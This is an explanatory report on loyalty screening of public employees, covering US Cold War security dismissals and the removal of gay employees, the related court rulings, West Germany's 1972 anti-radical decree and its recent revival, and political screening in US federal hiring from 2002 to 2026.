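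Employees who were citizens and had completed their probation were entitled to written charges, as specific as security allowed, and at least 30 days to reply. They could ask for a hearing before three officials from other agencies, but the head of their own agency made the final decision. From late May to the end of 1953, agencies reported 1,086 dismissals, 1,053 of them without a hearing. Some of the employees dismissed without a hearing were too new to qualify for one, and others did not ask.

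Decisions varied between departments. The State Department cleared Wolf Ladejinsky, an agricultural expert, but the Department of Agriculture then suspended him on what The Harvard Crimson called tenuous grounds. The Navy suspended Abraham Chasanow, a cartographer, for 13 months because of rumours that proved baseless, and would not let him confront the people who had spread them. Both men prevailed only after public protest.

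### The removal of gay and lesbian employees

Officials were already forcing gay men and lesbians out of government before 1953. In February 1950 a State Department official told senators that the department had removed 91 people for homosexuality. Eisenhower's order extended the practice to every agency and used "sexual perversion" as the official term.

The best official count covers only the order's first seven months. Agencies reported 2,486 dismissals and resignations in that time, and 207 of the people involved had information about "sex perversion" in their files. The State Department accounted for 49 of the 207, although it reported only 117 departures in all. The count omits rejected applicants and many employees at military installations that had not yet reported. It may also include people who left for other reasons, since it records what was in their files, not why they left.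 EBSCO says thousands of people faced dismissal over the whole period, which is plausible, but nobody kept a complete count.

The Army Map Service hired the astronomer Frank Kameny in July 1957 and dismissed him that December, officially for falsifying his application. The Civil Service Commission then barred him from all federal employment. He petitioned the Supreme Court without success in *Kameny v. Brucker* (Kameny, 1961) and later led the campaign against the policy.

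The main security argument was that a foreign agent could learn that an official was gay and blackmail them for secrets. This could work only if the official had access to secrets, was hiding their sexuality, and feared exposure more than the penalty for espionage. The government's own policy added to that fear, because exposure now meant losing one's career.

Investigators found little evidence that such blackmail had happened. A Senate subcommittee under Clyde Hoey endorsed the argument in 1950, but the only case it described in detail was that of Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer before the First World War. It mentioned attempts to pressure American officials but did not name one who had given up secrets. In 1957 a Navy board under Captain S. H. Crittenden reported that it had found no factual data showing that gay people were a greater security risk than anyone else. The Navy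 kept the report secret until the 1970s.

Joseph Petersen's case, cited in the contemporary press article *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, gave defenders of the crackdown a better example of a related problem. Petersen worked for a highly secret agency, and Truman's programme had cleared him for loyalty. In 1954 prosecutors charged him with taking classified documents. He had passed secrets to the Dutch, apparently out of friendship with a codebreaker he knew from the war. His case shows that a loyalty check can miss someone careless with secrets, but it is not evidence of blackmail.

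### Dismissal totals as campaign claims

In the autumn of 1953 the White House announced that 1,456 employees had left for security reasons in the programme's first four months. Time reported that the new administration had hired only five of them, so the rest appeared to be Truman's responsibility. By January 1954 the total was more than 2,200. Governor Thomas Dewey of New York, Attorney General Herbert Brownell and other Republicans cited the figure in speeches as evidence of subversion under Truman. Democrats attacked it and pressed for a breakdown.

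In March, the Civil Service Commission gave Congress a breakdown of the cases by the information in each person's file. By then the total for 1953 had reached 2,486.

| Information in the file | People |
|---|---|
| Subversive activities or associations, security violations, or refusal to testify | 429 |
| "Sex perversion" | 207 |
| Convictions for felonies or misdemeanours | 636 |
| Anything else covered by the order | 1,455 |

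The categories overlap, so they add up to more than 2,486. The Commission's summary gives 492 for the first category, but the agencies' own figures add up to 429. By the agencies' figures, at most about 17 percent of the cases involved possible subversion, and a file in that category could contain nothing more than an unproven report about someone's friends.

The total also included 1,400 resignations. Agencies counted anyone who resigned with unfavourable information on file, even if nobody had charged them or told them about it. A typist who left for a better job could therefore be counted as a "security risk" in a campaign speech. About 172,000 federal employees resigned for all reasons between June and December 1953, so some of the 1,400 probably left for reasons unrelated to security.

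A draft of the Commission's reporting form would have avoided the confusion by separating dismissals on security grounds from dismissals for other adverse information, but the final form combined them. The report that Lay circulated does not explain the change, but the combined figure was more useful to Republican speakers, who wanted a large number.

The administration eventually claimed 9,600 removals. Shortly before the 1956 election, a Harvard Crimson article plainly hostile to Eisenhower reported that a congressional inquiry had found only 342 employees removed as security risks, many of them hired since 1953. The lower number probably covers only formal dismissals under the 1950 law. The Commission acknowledged in 1954 that its investigations had not uncovered any Communists, according to *Executive Orders 9835 and 10450 (1947, 1953)*.

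### *Cole v. Young*: only sensitive posts

Kendrick Cole inspected food and drugs in New York for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. In November 1953 the department suspended him without pay for associating with alleged Communists and with the Nature Friends of America, a hiking organisation on the Attorney General's list. Cole refused to answer the charges because he considered them an invasion of his private associations. After the department dismissed him, he tried to appeal to the Civil Service Commission, as veterans ordinarily could. The Commission refused to hear him because the 1950 law allowed no such appeal.

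In 1956 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cole by six votes to three. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that Congress would not have named eleven sensitive agencies if it had thought every government job affected national security. If "national security" were that broad, an agency could call an inefficient worker a security threat and avoid the ordinary dismissal laws. The summary powers therefore applied only to sensitive positions. The government conceded that Cole had no access to secrets and could not influence policy against its interests, and nobody had determined that his job was sensitive.

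Justice Tom Clark, Truman's former Attorney General, dissented. He argued that nobody can know in advance which jobs are sensitive, and that a janitor might matter as much to security as the most senior person in the building. That is a fair point about buildings that hold secrets, but agencies could already designate janitors' jobs there as sensitive. By the end of 1953 they had designated 551,726 positions as sensitive in a workforce of about 2.35 million. The ruling protected the large majority of employees, though an agency could reduce that majority by designating more positions.

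The Supreme Court left the government free to dismiss a food inspector for doubtful loyalty, as long as it used the ordinary procedures and allowed an appeal. Senators Joseph McCarthy and James Eastland nevertheless accused the Court of issuing "one pro-Communist decision after another", according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Federal Loyalty Program Ruled Not Applicable to Non-Sensitive Jobs*.

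### *Greene v. McElroy*: evidence the accused could not see

The government also screened people who worked for its suppliers. William Greene was vice president and general manager of the Engineering and Research Corporation, which made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the Navy. The armed services had cleared him three times by 1950, but in 1951 a military board revoked his clearance because of his contacts with alleged Communists and Russian diplomats between 1943 and 1947. Greene said that the alleged Communists were friends of his former wife and that he had visited the Russian Embassy to sell the company's products. Company executives confirmed the reason for the visits, and an appeal board restored his clearance.

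In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy reversed this without a hearing. Greene could not do his job without access to Navy work, so the company had to let him go. He became an architectural draftsman, and his pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,700. When he got another hearing a year later, the board relied on confidential reports that he could not read, from informants he could not question and the board's members had not met.

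The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Greene in 1959. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must let them see the evidence and give them a chance to show that it is untrue. Witnesses may misremember, or lie out of malice, and cross-examination is the traditional way to find out. Dorothy Bailey had lacked this protection ten years earlier.

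But the Court's holding was narrower than Warren's language. It held that the Defense Department could not deprive Greene of his job in this way without explicit authorisation from the President or Congress, which neither had given. The Court did not decide whether either could authorise it. In 1960 Eisenhower issued an order that gave contractors' employees a general right to cross-examine witnesses, with exceptions for some confidential informants. The ruling had obliged a president to take responsibility for the procedure, and most people in Greene's position benefited, but the government could still use some secret evidence.

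### *Norton v. Macy* and the 1975 rules

Gay employees had more difficulty in court because agencies could describe their dismissals as a matter of morals, and judges were reluctant to second-guess them. In 1963 the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of William Dew, an air traffic controller who had admitted to homosexual acts in his youth. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but the Federal Aviation Agency gave in before the Court could rule. Laudau's *FAA Aide Fired in Morals Case Rehired With $26,000 Back Pay* reported that Dew had meanwhile worked as a truck driver. In 1965, in *Scott v. Macy* (349 F.2d 182), the same court told the Commission that it could not reject an applicant with a vague label such as "homosexual conduct". It had to specify the conduct and explain why it made the person unfit for the job.

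Clifford Norton was a budget analyst at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Early one morning in October 1963, two officers of the Washington police Morals Squad saw him pick up a man in his car near Lafayette Square, drive once around the square, and drop him off. They followed Norton home, arrested him, and questioned him for two hours about his sexual history before giving him a traffic ticket. The police also called NASA's security chief, who listened secretly to part of the interrogation and then questioned Norton himself until after 6 a.m. NASA dismissed Norton for "immoral conduct".

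The NASA official who dismissed Norton described his work as very good and was not worried about security. He had asked whether there was any way to keep Norton, but his advisers told him that dismissal was the agency's custom. NASA's remaining argument was that a future incident might embarrass the agency.

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one in 1969 that this was not enough to justify the dismissal. Bazelon (1969), in *Clifford L. Norton, Appellant, v. John Macy et al., Appellees*, relied on the law that allowed the government to dismiss protected employees only for reasons that would "promote the efficiency of the service". He held that an agency had to show a specific and reasonably foreseeable connection between the employee's conduct and its work. Otherwise, he warned, a claim of embarrassment could hide personal dislike or a moral judgment that the law did not allow. Judge Edward Tamm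 dissented, arguing that gay employees were exposed to extortion and public reproach, and that courts should leave such decisions to agencies. Bazelon accepted that blackmail could be relevant in some jobs, but NASA had not relied on it.

The Civil Service Commission continued to exclude gay people as a class until 1973, when a federal court in California ordered it to stop. That December, the Commission told its staff to look for evidence that a person's conduct affected their fitness for the job. In July 1975 it published guidelines for a revised rule that no longer listed "immoral" conduct as a ground for disqualification (Civil Service Commission, 1975). Evaluators had to consider the kind of job, how serious and recent the conduct was, and the person's age at the time. They also had to apply the same standard to heterosexual and homosexual conduct.

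The new test still left room for argument about what affects an agency's work. John Singer, a typist in Seattle, told his employer he was gay when it hired him in 1971. He later applied to marry a man and spoke to newspapers about it. His supervisor rated his work highly, but the Commission had him dismissed in 1972 for "flaunting" his homosexuality. In *Singer v. United States Civil Service Commission*, Jameson (1976) upheld the dismissal under the old rules that January, reasoning that the publicity could reduce public confidence in the government. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 1977. The blackmail argument could not explain Singer's dismissal because he was openly gay, and a government concerned mainly about blackmail should have preferred employees like him to those who kept quiet.

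### Which oaths the Supreme Court allowed

Loyalty screening also included oaths and declarations. Today in Civil Liberties History distinguishes the traditional promise to uphold the Constitution from Cold War oaths in which people swore that they did not belong to the Communist Party or similar groups. Applicants were also asked about their memberships on the federal application form. In 1940 they were asked whether they belonged to an organisation that advocated overthrowing the government, and from 1947 whether they had ever been members of the Communist Party.

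In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court reviewed New York's loyalty rules for public teachers. Harry Keyishian, an English instructor at the state university in Buffalo, had refused to sign a certificate that he was not a Communist, and the university did not renew his contract. New York dropped the certificate during the lawsuit but kept the underlying laws, which barred teachers for "seditious" words and treated Communist Party membership as evidence of unfitness. The Court struck down these provisions by five votes to four. It held that the ban on seditious speech was too vague for teachers to know what they could safely say. It also held that the state could not penalise someone for knowingly belonging to the party without showing that they specifically intended to further its illegal aims. Clark dissented again, arguing that the state had a right to protect itself.

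*Cole v. Richardson* (1972) concerned Lucretia Richardson, a sociologist at Boston State Hospital who lost her job when she refused to take the Massachusetts oath for public employees. The oath required them to swear to uphold and defend the federal and state constitutions, and to oppose the overthrow of either government by force or other illegal means. The Court upheld it by four votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger read the promise to "oppose" overthrow as a commitment not to use illegal force, not a duty to act against revolutionaries. The dissenters thought the word was too vague to justify criminal penalties for breaking the oath.

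These rulings differ mainly in what the employee had to reveal or promise. Richardson could take her oath whatever party she belonged to, as long as she meant to act within the law. The certificate required of Keyishian covered political membership, and the laws behind it let the state infer future misconduct from the answer. The permitted kind of oath is closer to a pledge of fidelity to law and would be acceptable under any lawful administration. It is also nearly useless for catching spies, because they would swear it too.

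### What the courts left untouched

The 1975 rules still listed "reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved", Truman's wording from 1951, as a ground for exclusion. *Keyishian* restricted the evidence that could support such a doubt, but the courts did not require the government to stop asking about loyalty.

The courts left agency heads with broad powers over sensitive posts and avoided deciding whether the Constitution allows dismissals based on secret informants. Most victories against the program depended on statutes or on missing authorisation, so Congress or a president could reverse much of their effect without amending the Constitution.

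The new policy on gay employees covered about 90 percent of the government's 2.6 million civilian workers, according to Time's *Gays on the March*, but not the FBI or the CIA. The government continued to deny security clearances to gay people because of the supposed risk of blackmail. Many agencies relaxed this practice over the following years, though individual supervisors still used it occasionally until President Bill Clinton formally ended it in August 1995, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton Ends Prohibition of Security Clearances for Gays* (1995).

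## West Germany's screening for loyalty to the constitution

West German law specified what civil servants had to be loyal to, which the American programmes never did. It required them to stand up for the "free democratic basic order", the core principles of the 1949 constitution, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in 1975 that this did not mean supporting the government in power. That definition was not enough to keep screening out of party politics. Nearly everyone the authorities rejected or dismissed was on the left, and the outcome could depend on which party governed the state where a person applied.

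### Why civil servants had to defend the constitution

West German civil servants had to "by their entire conduct bear witness to the free democratic constitutional system" and act to uphold it, as the European Court of Human Rights' *Vogt v. Germany* (1995) translates the requirement. Applicants had to satisfy the authorities in advance that they would do so at all times, which put the burden of proof on them, much as Truman's "reasonable doubt" test had done in 1951.

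The duty of loyalty was a response to the fate of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that the Nazis destroyed in 1933. Many of its officials felt little attachment to it, and the Nazis then turned the civil service into an instrument of their party. The founders of the new state wanted a "militant democracy", one that may act against its enemies before they are strong enough to abolish it. The constitution therefore allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to overthrow the democratic order. The Court banned the Communist Party of Germany in 1956.

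The new state was much more lenient towards former Nazis. *Niemals geht man so ganz* (Kingreen 2025) describes a 1951 law that gave most officials of the Nazi state their positions back. The main exceptions were serious offenders and some Gestapo staff. In 1973 more than half of the heads of department, division and section in the federal ministries were former members of the Nazi Party. Past membership of a defunct party is arguably less of a threat than present membership of an active one, but this history helps explain why many people were angry when a state still run in considerable part by officials who had served the Nazis began to question the loyalty of young left-wing applicants.

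### The decree of 28 January 1972

By the early 1970s the student movement had split into small communist groups and the Red Army Faction, which carried out terrorist attacks. Other former protesters hoped to change the country by working inside its institutions, and conservatives feared that West Germany would become a socialist state like East Germany. Chancellor Willy Brandt, a Social Democrat (SPD), was negotiating with the communist governments to the east. Kingreen thinks Brandt wanted to prove that these negotiations did not make him soft on communism at home.

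Brandt and the heads of the state governments agreed on the decree, known as the *Radikalenerlass*, on 28 January 1972. Under it, the public service would not hire applicants who engaged in anti-constitutional activities. Mere membership in an organisation with anti-constitutional aims created a doubt that would normally justify rejection. Similar principles applied to existing civil servants and other public employees. Authorities used the decree, which was not itself a law, to interpret the duty of loyalty already in the statutes.

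The main tool was the routine inquiry, in which the hiring authority asked the domestic intelligence service, the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, whether it knew of any anti-constitutional activity by an applicant. The authority did this for every applicant, even without grounds for suspicion. If the service reported something, the authority called the applicant to a hearing, and it rejected those who could not dispel the doubt. Rejected applicants could go to court, but WSWS (2023), a socialist news site, says that cases usually took years, during which the applicant had no job.

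The Humanistische Union, a civil liberties organisation, collected questions from these hearings. According to its *1984 schon 1975*, officials asked applicants whether they belonged to the German Communist Party (DKP), which was legal, but also whether they belonged to the main teachers' union or had been in a socialist youth group. In one check on a professor, investigators reported his links to the Easter marches, a peace movement, and his work on a student newspaper. Rhineland-Palatinate summoned a member of the Free Democrats (FDP), a party then in the federal government. Some of these examples had very little to do with overthrowing the constitution, though they come from a critic and may not be typical.

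### How many people the authorities checked and rejected

Kingreen gives the usual estimates for 1972 to 1991: about 3.5 million inquiries, 1,250 rejected applicants and 260 dismissals. The states kept incomplete statistics, and an estimate from the late 1970s was that only about a million people had been checked. The larger figure counts inquiries, so someone who applied for two jobs could be counted twice. The figure for rejections also warrants some caution, because WSWS attributes a count of 1,250 to a group campaigning against the decree.

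On these figures, about one inquiry in 2,800 led to a rejection. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Left Party, says that the intelligence service had information in about 35,000 cases, or one percent. WSWS reports roughly similar official figures for 1973 to mid-1975, with 450,000 inquiries, 5,700 cases with information and 328 rejections. Most people with an intelligence file were therefore not rejected, but they may still have had to explain their politics to an employer. The rejection figures also do not include people who avoided a meeting or never applied.

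About 80 percent of those affected were teachers or trainee teachers. Others worked at universities, in the police or in the armed forces. The state also ran the railways and the post office, so the duty of loyalty covered train drivers and postal workers, who had few opportunities to undermine the constitution at work.

The decree's neutral wording also covered the far right, but Kingreen writes that the authorities applied it almost exclusively to people they considered left-wing extremists. This does not prove bias, because the intelligence service might have found more left-wing extremists among the young graduates applying for these jobs. But the disparity is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

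### The Constitutional Court's 1975 decision

The leading case concerned a law graduate in Schleswig-Holstein who applied for the practical training required of all German lawyers. The president of the higher regional court turned him down, partly because as a student he had attended events held by the "Red Cell Law" group at Kiel University. An administrative court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the state's loyalty requirement was constitutional.

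On 22 May 1975 the Court upheld the requirement. It held that civil servants had to identify with the constitutional order and clearly dissociate themselves from groups that attacked the state. An attitude that was formally correct but "uninterested, indifferent and, at heart, distant" was not enough. They did not have to identify with "the aims or a particular policy of the Government in power", and the Court held that an entirely uncritical civil service was in nobody's interest.

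Loyalty to the constitution demanded much more than obeying the law. A supervisor can judge from officials' conduct whether they obey the law, but nobody can observe whether they are inwardly distant from the constitution. An authority that has to judge inner attitudes will tend to rely on outward signs such as membership in an organization.

The Court also refused to make the duty of loyalty depend on a person's job. As Kingreen puts it, a municipal gardener had to identify with the constitution as actively as the head of the city's legal department. In the United States, by contrast, *Cole v. Young* (1956) had limited summary security dismissals to sensitive posts.

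The most disputed part of the decision was about political parties. Only the Constitutional Court can declare a party unconstitutional, and until it does, the party and its members may operate freely. The Court nevertheless said authorities could count membership of a legal party as one factor against an applicant. Justice Hans Rupp dissented, arguing that a party exists only through its members and the state can weaken it by penalising them. Justice Walter Seuffert, also dissenting, thought membership alone could never justify a rejection. The majority did not need to address party membership, since the Red Cell was not a party.

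### *Vogt v. Germany*

Dorothea Vogt taught German and French at a secondary school in Jever, Lower Saxony. She had joined the DKP in 1972, and the authorities knew this when they made her a permanent civil servant in 1979. In 1982 they began disciplinary proceedings because she distributed leaflets, held party posts and stood for election. They suspended her in 1986, and a disciplinary court ordered her dismissal in 1987. The German courts accepted that her work was beyond reproach and that she sincerely believed her activities were compatible with the constitution, but they considered both facts irrelevant. In the United States, *Keyishian* had required proof that a party member intended to further the party's illegal aims.

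The government told the European Court of Human Rights that the DKP wanted to overthrow the democratic order and took instructions from the East German and Soviet communist parties. It argued that teachers had a special responsibility to pass on democratic values, and that Vogt had become more active in the party despite repeated warnings.

The judges agreed that a democracy may require its civil servants to be loyal to its constitutional principles, and that Germany's history gave it good reason to do so. But they found the absolute nature of the German duty "striking". It made no distinction between ranks or between work and private life, and no other member state of the Council of Europe seemed to have anything as strict. Vogt's job involved no security risk, nobody accused her of indoctrinating pupils, and years of investigation had not turned up a single anti-constitutional statement.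 The authorities had also waited four years to suspend her, so they could not have thought her pupils were in urgent danger. The Court concluded that dismissing her was disproportionate and violated her freedom of expression and association.

The vote was ten to nine in Vogt's favour. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier sided with her by thirteen votes to one. The lone dissenter, Soyer (1993), in *Vogt v. Germany*, considered the dismissal justified and began from the DKP's declared aim of overthrowing the constitutional order. On that view, Vogt's good conduct in class matters little, because she held office in an organisation whose purpose was incompatible with her oath.

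The *Vogt* ruling does little for most of the people the decree affected. It protected a permanent official from dismissal, but by the usual figures the authorities rejected almost five applicants for every employee they dismissed. The European Court of Human Rights had held in 1986 that the Convention contains no right to be recruited to the civil service, and it repeated this in *Vogt*.

### Whether a democracy can wait for misconduct

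The best argument for militant democracy is that an anti-democratic official may work impeccably for years and become dangerous only in a crisis, when it is too late to begin disciplinary proceedings. In its 1975 decision, the court warned that state and society have no chance in a crisis if they cannot rely on their officials. If that is right, Vogt's good record as a teacher is weak evidence of what she would have done if the DKP had been close to power.

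However, party membership is weak evidence of this. Vogt said she had joined to work for peace and oppose neo-fascism, and the courts believed her. The young lawyer from Kiel completed his training in Bremen, and Kingreen knows of no sign that he endangered the constitution there. The French political scientist Alfred Grosser, whose family had fled the Nazis, argued in 1975 that conformism threatened German democracy more than small hostile groups did. He thought the checks encouraged conformism by teaching young people which causes were safe to join.

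The timing argument is stronger for police officers, judges and soldiers, who can use force or decide cases, than for train drivers. It also supports looking closely at what a person has said and done. Kingreen sensibly proposes that an authority should not count chairing a legal party against someone, but may consider what they say as its chair.

### The return of checks in 2025 and 2026

The parties soon disagreed about the decree. The SPD and FDP tried to replace it with a federal law, but states led by the Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian allies blocked the bill in the upper house. The SPD- and FDP-led states then declared the decree void, according to bpb (1976), the federal agency for civic education. The federal government stopped routine inquiries in 1979. Bavaria, the last state to stop them, did so in 1991.

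Several states have since brought them back, mainly out of concern about the far right. Kingreen describes the rules in the first five states below, and ntv's *Schleswig-Holstein plant Verfassungsschutz-Check für Beamte* (2026) reports the sixth state's plan.

| State | Whom the authorities check |
|---|---|
| Brandenburg | Applicants for the civil service generally |
| Mecklenburg-Vorpommern | New judges and police officers |
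| Hamburg | New police officers |
| Lower Saxony | New police officers |
| Bavaria | Applicants, with their consent |
| Schleswig-Holstein | All applicants for state service (planned in June 2026) |

Kingreen doubts that consent in Bavaria is voluntary, since an applicant who refuses risks losing the job. He also thinks the practice needs a proper law, because the Constitutional Court ruled in 1983 that the state may not collect and share personal data without one.

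Rhineland-Palatinate extended checks to people who are not civil servants. By law, the state does not fund the salaries of parliamentary staff it considers extremist, and it had checked about 600 people by August 2026, according to ntv's *Verfassungsgerichtshof entscheidet über AfD-Klage* (2026). The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party with seats in the federal parliament and almost every state parliament, challenged the law and lost, as Rath reported in September in *AfD verliert am Verfassungsgericht* (2026). The party is also contesting the requirement that the state's mayors be loyal to the constitution. The hearing is set for 10 December, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *AfD klagt gegen Regeln für Bürgermeisterwahlen* (2026).

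The AfD is legal, so its members raise the same problem as members of the DKP did. In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 percent of respondents opposed banning the party and 38 percent were in favour. Berlin offered a local AfD politician a place to study for the police, then withdrew the offer when it learned of his political office, according to the news report *Trotz Zusage*. MOZ's *Gericht stoppt Verbeamtung eines AfD-Politikers* (2026) reports that a court provisionally sided with Berlin in June 2026, citing doubts about his loyalty. In August the federal police opened disciplinary proceedings against an officer who was standing as an AfD candidate (Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Disziplinarverfahren gegen AfD-Polizist*).

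Courts disagree about how much membership of a legal party should count. A man who had held posts in the Third Way, a small neo-Nazi party, applied for legal training in several states. Saxony's constitutional court ruled for him, partly because the party had not been banned. In October 2024, the Federal Administrative Court upheld Bavaria's refusal to admit him. A court in Saxony-Anhalt has gone further in gun cases and treats membership of the AfD's branch there as generally enough to make someone unreliable under gun law, according to beck-aktuell's *Es bleibt dabei* (2026).

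Authorities have also rejected people over ties to groups other than the AfD. In November 2026 a court let the city of Karlsruhe deny civil-servant status to an employee who taught as a volunteer at a mosque that the intelligence service links to the Muslim Brotherhood (beck-aktuell's *Zweifel an der Verfassungstreue* (2026)). Bavaria refused to admit a climate activist to teacher training, partly because her group used terms such as "profit maximisation", which the education ministry associated with communist ideology. Kingreen objects that criticising capitalism is lawful and does not threaten democracy. The activist may also have committed offences during protests, which could be a valid reason to reject her, but no court had convicted her when Kingreen wrote.

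### What happened when the government changed

Two cases come close to directly testing whether a change of government changes the outcome of screening. In the 1970s CDU-led Schleswig-Holstein rejected the law graduate from Kiel, while SPD-led Bremen admitted him. Bremen reasoned that the state should let graduates finish training that only the state provides, so it did not have to decide whether he was loyal. In 1990 the SPD and the Greens took power in Lower Saxony and repealed the state's version of the decree. Vogt was back in her job by February 1991, although she was still a DKP member and the statute the courts had used to dismiss her had not changed. The new government clearly made a difference, though the end of the Cold War may also have contributed.

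Politics influenced decisions about whom to check and which groups to regard as hostile to the constitution, although the standard did not refer to any government's policies. The domestic intelligence services, which supply much of the evidence, answer to interior ministers, who are politicians. Applicants can challenge the result in independent courts, which Dorothy Bailey largely could not do, but the courts often accept group membership as evidence.

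The AfD makes the question harder to apply. ZDFheute's *Debatte um Befehlsverweigerung bei AfD-Sieg* (2026) reports that before the 2026 election in Saxony-Anhalt, Germans debated whether police officers could refuse orders from an AfD-led government. Such a government would probably stop treating AfD membership as a sign of disloyalty, and could direct the checks at left-wing groups instead. These changes would not show that the present checks are partisan, because a party that really was hostile to the constitution would also want to weaken them. When the incoming party is the suspected threat, it is more useful to ask whether an independent court would reach the same result from the person's words and actions, without knowing their party.

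In 2017 the Constitutional Court narrowed its definition of the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Kingreen argues that the loyalty duty should now cover only these principles. Authorities could then still reject an applicant who wanted to deny some citizens equal rights, but not one who only wanted to abolish capitalism by lawful means.

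## Political questions in US federal hiring, 2002 to 2026

West Germany screened applicants under a published decree. In the 2000s, political appointees at the US Justice Department screened applicants secretly, because the law barred them from choosing career staff by party. In 2025 the Trump administration instead put a question about the President's policies on the application form for many career jobs, where it stayed until a federal judge blocked it in September 2026.

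### Secret screening at the Justice Department

In 2008 the Justice Department's Inspector General and its Office of Professional Responsibility published two joint reports on political hiring. The June report dealt mainly with the Honors Program, through which the department hires lawyers into career jobs straight from law school or a judicial clerkship. Career staff largely ran the selection until 2002, when aides to Attorney General John Ashcroft gave a screening committee, made up mostly of political appointees, a veto over the candidates the department's divisions wanted to interview.

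The investigators sorted the applications by the political leanings they revealed. For example, they counted membership in the American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group, as a liberal affiliation and membership in the Federalist Society as a conservative one. They then compared how often the committee had rejected applicants of each leaning.

| Affiliation visible in the application | Rejected in 2002 | Rejected in 2006 |
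|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 80% | 55% |
| Conservative | 9% | 18% |
| Neither | 29% | 23% |

Fewer than 50 candidates had a conservative affiliation in either year, so the rates for that group are imprecise, but the gaps are much too large to be due to chance. To check whether liberal applicants had weaker records, the investigators compared only candidates with strong academic results, and the gap remained.

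The statistics were similar for both years, but the investigators reached different conclusions. For 2002 they could not prove that any committee member had deliberately rejected people for their politics. They had more evidence for 2006. Esther Slater McDonald, a political appointee on the committee, had searched the internet for applicants' writings and organisations and had written hostile notes on their applications about liberal affiliations. The report concluded that she and the committee's head, Michael Elston, had broken civil service law and department policy.

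The July report was about Monica Goodling, the department's liaison with the White House. She searched for candidates' names alongside terms such as "republican", "florida recount" and "spotted owl", and she asked in interviews, "What is it about George W. Bush that makes you want to serve him?" The question is reasonable for a future political appointee, but Goodling also asked it of people who wanted career posts, some of whom she was considering for both kinds of job at once. She blocked an experienced terrorism prosecutor from a temporary post at headquarters because his wife was active in the Democratic Party. She and other aides also chose immigration judges, who are career officials, partly by their politics. The search for acceptable candidates left vacancies open while cases piled up.

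Those responsible faced mild consequences. Goodling, Elston and McDonald had all left the department, so it could not discipline them. Attorney General Michael Mukasey said breaking civil service law was not in itself a crime and ruled out prosecuting them. He also refused to dismiss the people they had hired, who had done nothing wrong. The Virginia State Bar reprimanded Goodling in 2011.

Applicants had little chance to object to their rejection at first because nobody had told them the reason. Several sued after the reports came out. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit let three of them pursue claims under the Privacy Act, which restricts the records agencies may keep about people's political activities. The department had destroyed the applications with the committee's handwritten notes, and the court held that a judge could infer from the destruction that the notes had recorded the applicants'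 politics.

### The Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14170, which called for a plan to recruit only people "dedicated to the furtherance of American ideals, values, and interests". It also aimed to keep out anyone unwilling "to faithfully serve the Executive Branch", according to E&E News' *OPM backs off pro-Trump essay requirement for job applicants*. The President's domestic policy adviser and the acting director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the resulting Merit Hiring Plan on May 29, according to OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The administration therefore set this standard itself, without new legislation.

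The plan added four short essays to applications for career jobs at grade GS-5 and above. GS-5 is a junior grade on the government's main pay scale, typical for a new college graduate. The essays asked about:

- the applicant's commitment to the Constitution and the country's founding principles
- how the applicant would make government more efficient
- how the applicant would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities" in the job
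- the applicant's work ethic

For the essay on the President's priorities, applicants were told to pick one or two orders or initiatives "significant to you" and explain how they would help implement them. This essay asked about support for the incumbents' programme, and it is hard to read it as merely another way of asking about loyalty to the Constitution, because a separate essay covered that. Democracy Forward (2025), a legal group representing the unions that sued over the plan, accepted in their complaint that some of the other essays related to job performance.

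OPM exempted teachers, seasonal workers and "Wage Grade" employees (mostly manual and trades workers) and let agencies exempt others. Agencies still used the question widely. The unions found it on postings for a meatcutter and a crane operator, which are usually Wage Grade jobs, and for nurses, air traffic controllers and more than 200 wildfire-related jobs.

News From The States reported an early count of 849 current postings with the essay questions, just over 4 percent of the questionnaires then on the government's jobs site. By early November 2025 the question had appeared on more than 5,800 postings in all, and by September 2026 on more than 70,000, according to the unions' lawyers. These counts don't show how many people answered the question, since a posting can attract hundreds of applicants or very few.

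Some applicants were trying to get their old work back. The Department of Education laid off staff in 2025 and then advertised nearly identical jobs that included the question. A statistician who had lost her job there saw one of these postings. Unlike her earlier appointment, her application to return depended on an essay about the President's policies.

### Who read the answers

PEER, a group that represents environmental staff in government, complained about the essays to the Office of Special Counsel. Twelve days later, on June 23, 2025, OPM issued the guidance that ruled out scoring the answers. OPM also said agencies should not use the answers to decide whether an applicant was qualified, or reject anyone for leaving them blank. According to PEER, managers were to treat the essays like a cover letter.

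Essays treated like cover letters can still affect who is hired. Managers rarely score cover letters, but they read them to help choose between qualified people. Wagner (2025) reported in Government Executive that the guidance sent the essays to the hiring manager and, once the manager had recommended a candidate, to the agency's leaders or someone they designated. By that stage every remaining candidate is qualified, so a rule against using the essays to judge qualifications does little to keep them from influencing the choice.

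OPM and the White House then increased agency leaders' influence over hiring. In October 2025 Trump ordered agencies to set up hiring committees that included senior political appointees. Under guidance issued that month, the appointees were to make sure that hiring was consistent with the administration's priorities and not to "routinely defer" to other people's recommendations. In February 2026 OPM also issued *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*.

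The best direct evidence that officials meant to use the answers is a remark at an OPM training session in August 2025. According to the unions' brief, an OPM official said that having this information before making a final offer was "a very specific priority for this administration". The official may have been thinking of all four essays or only of paperwork. But if nobody intended to consider the answers, it should not have mattered whether they arrived before or after the offer.

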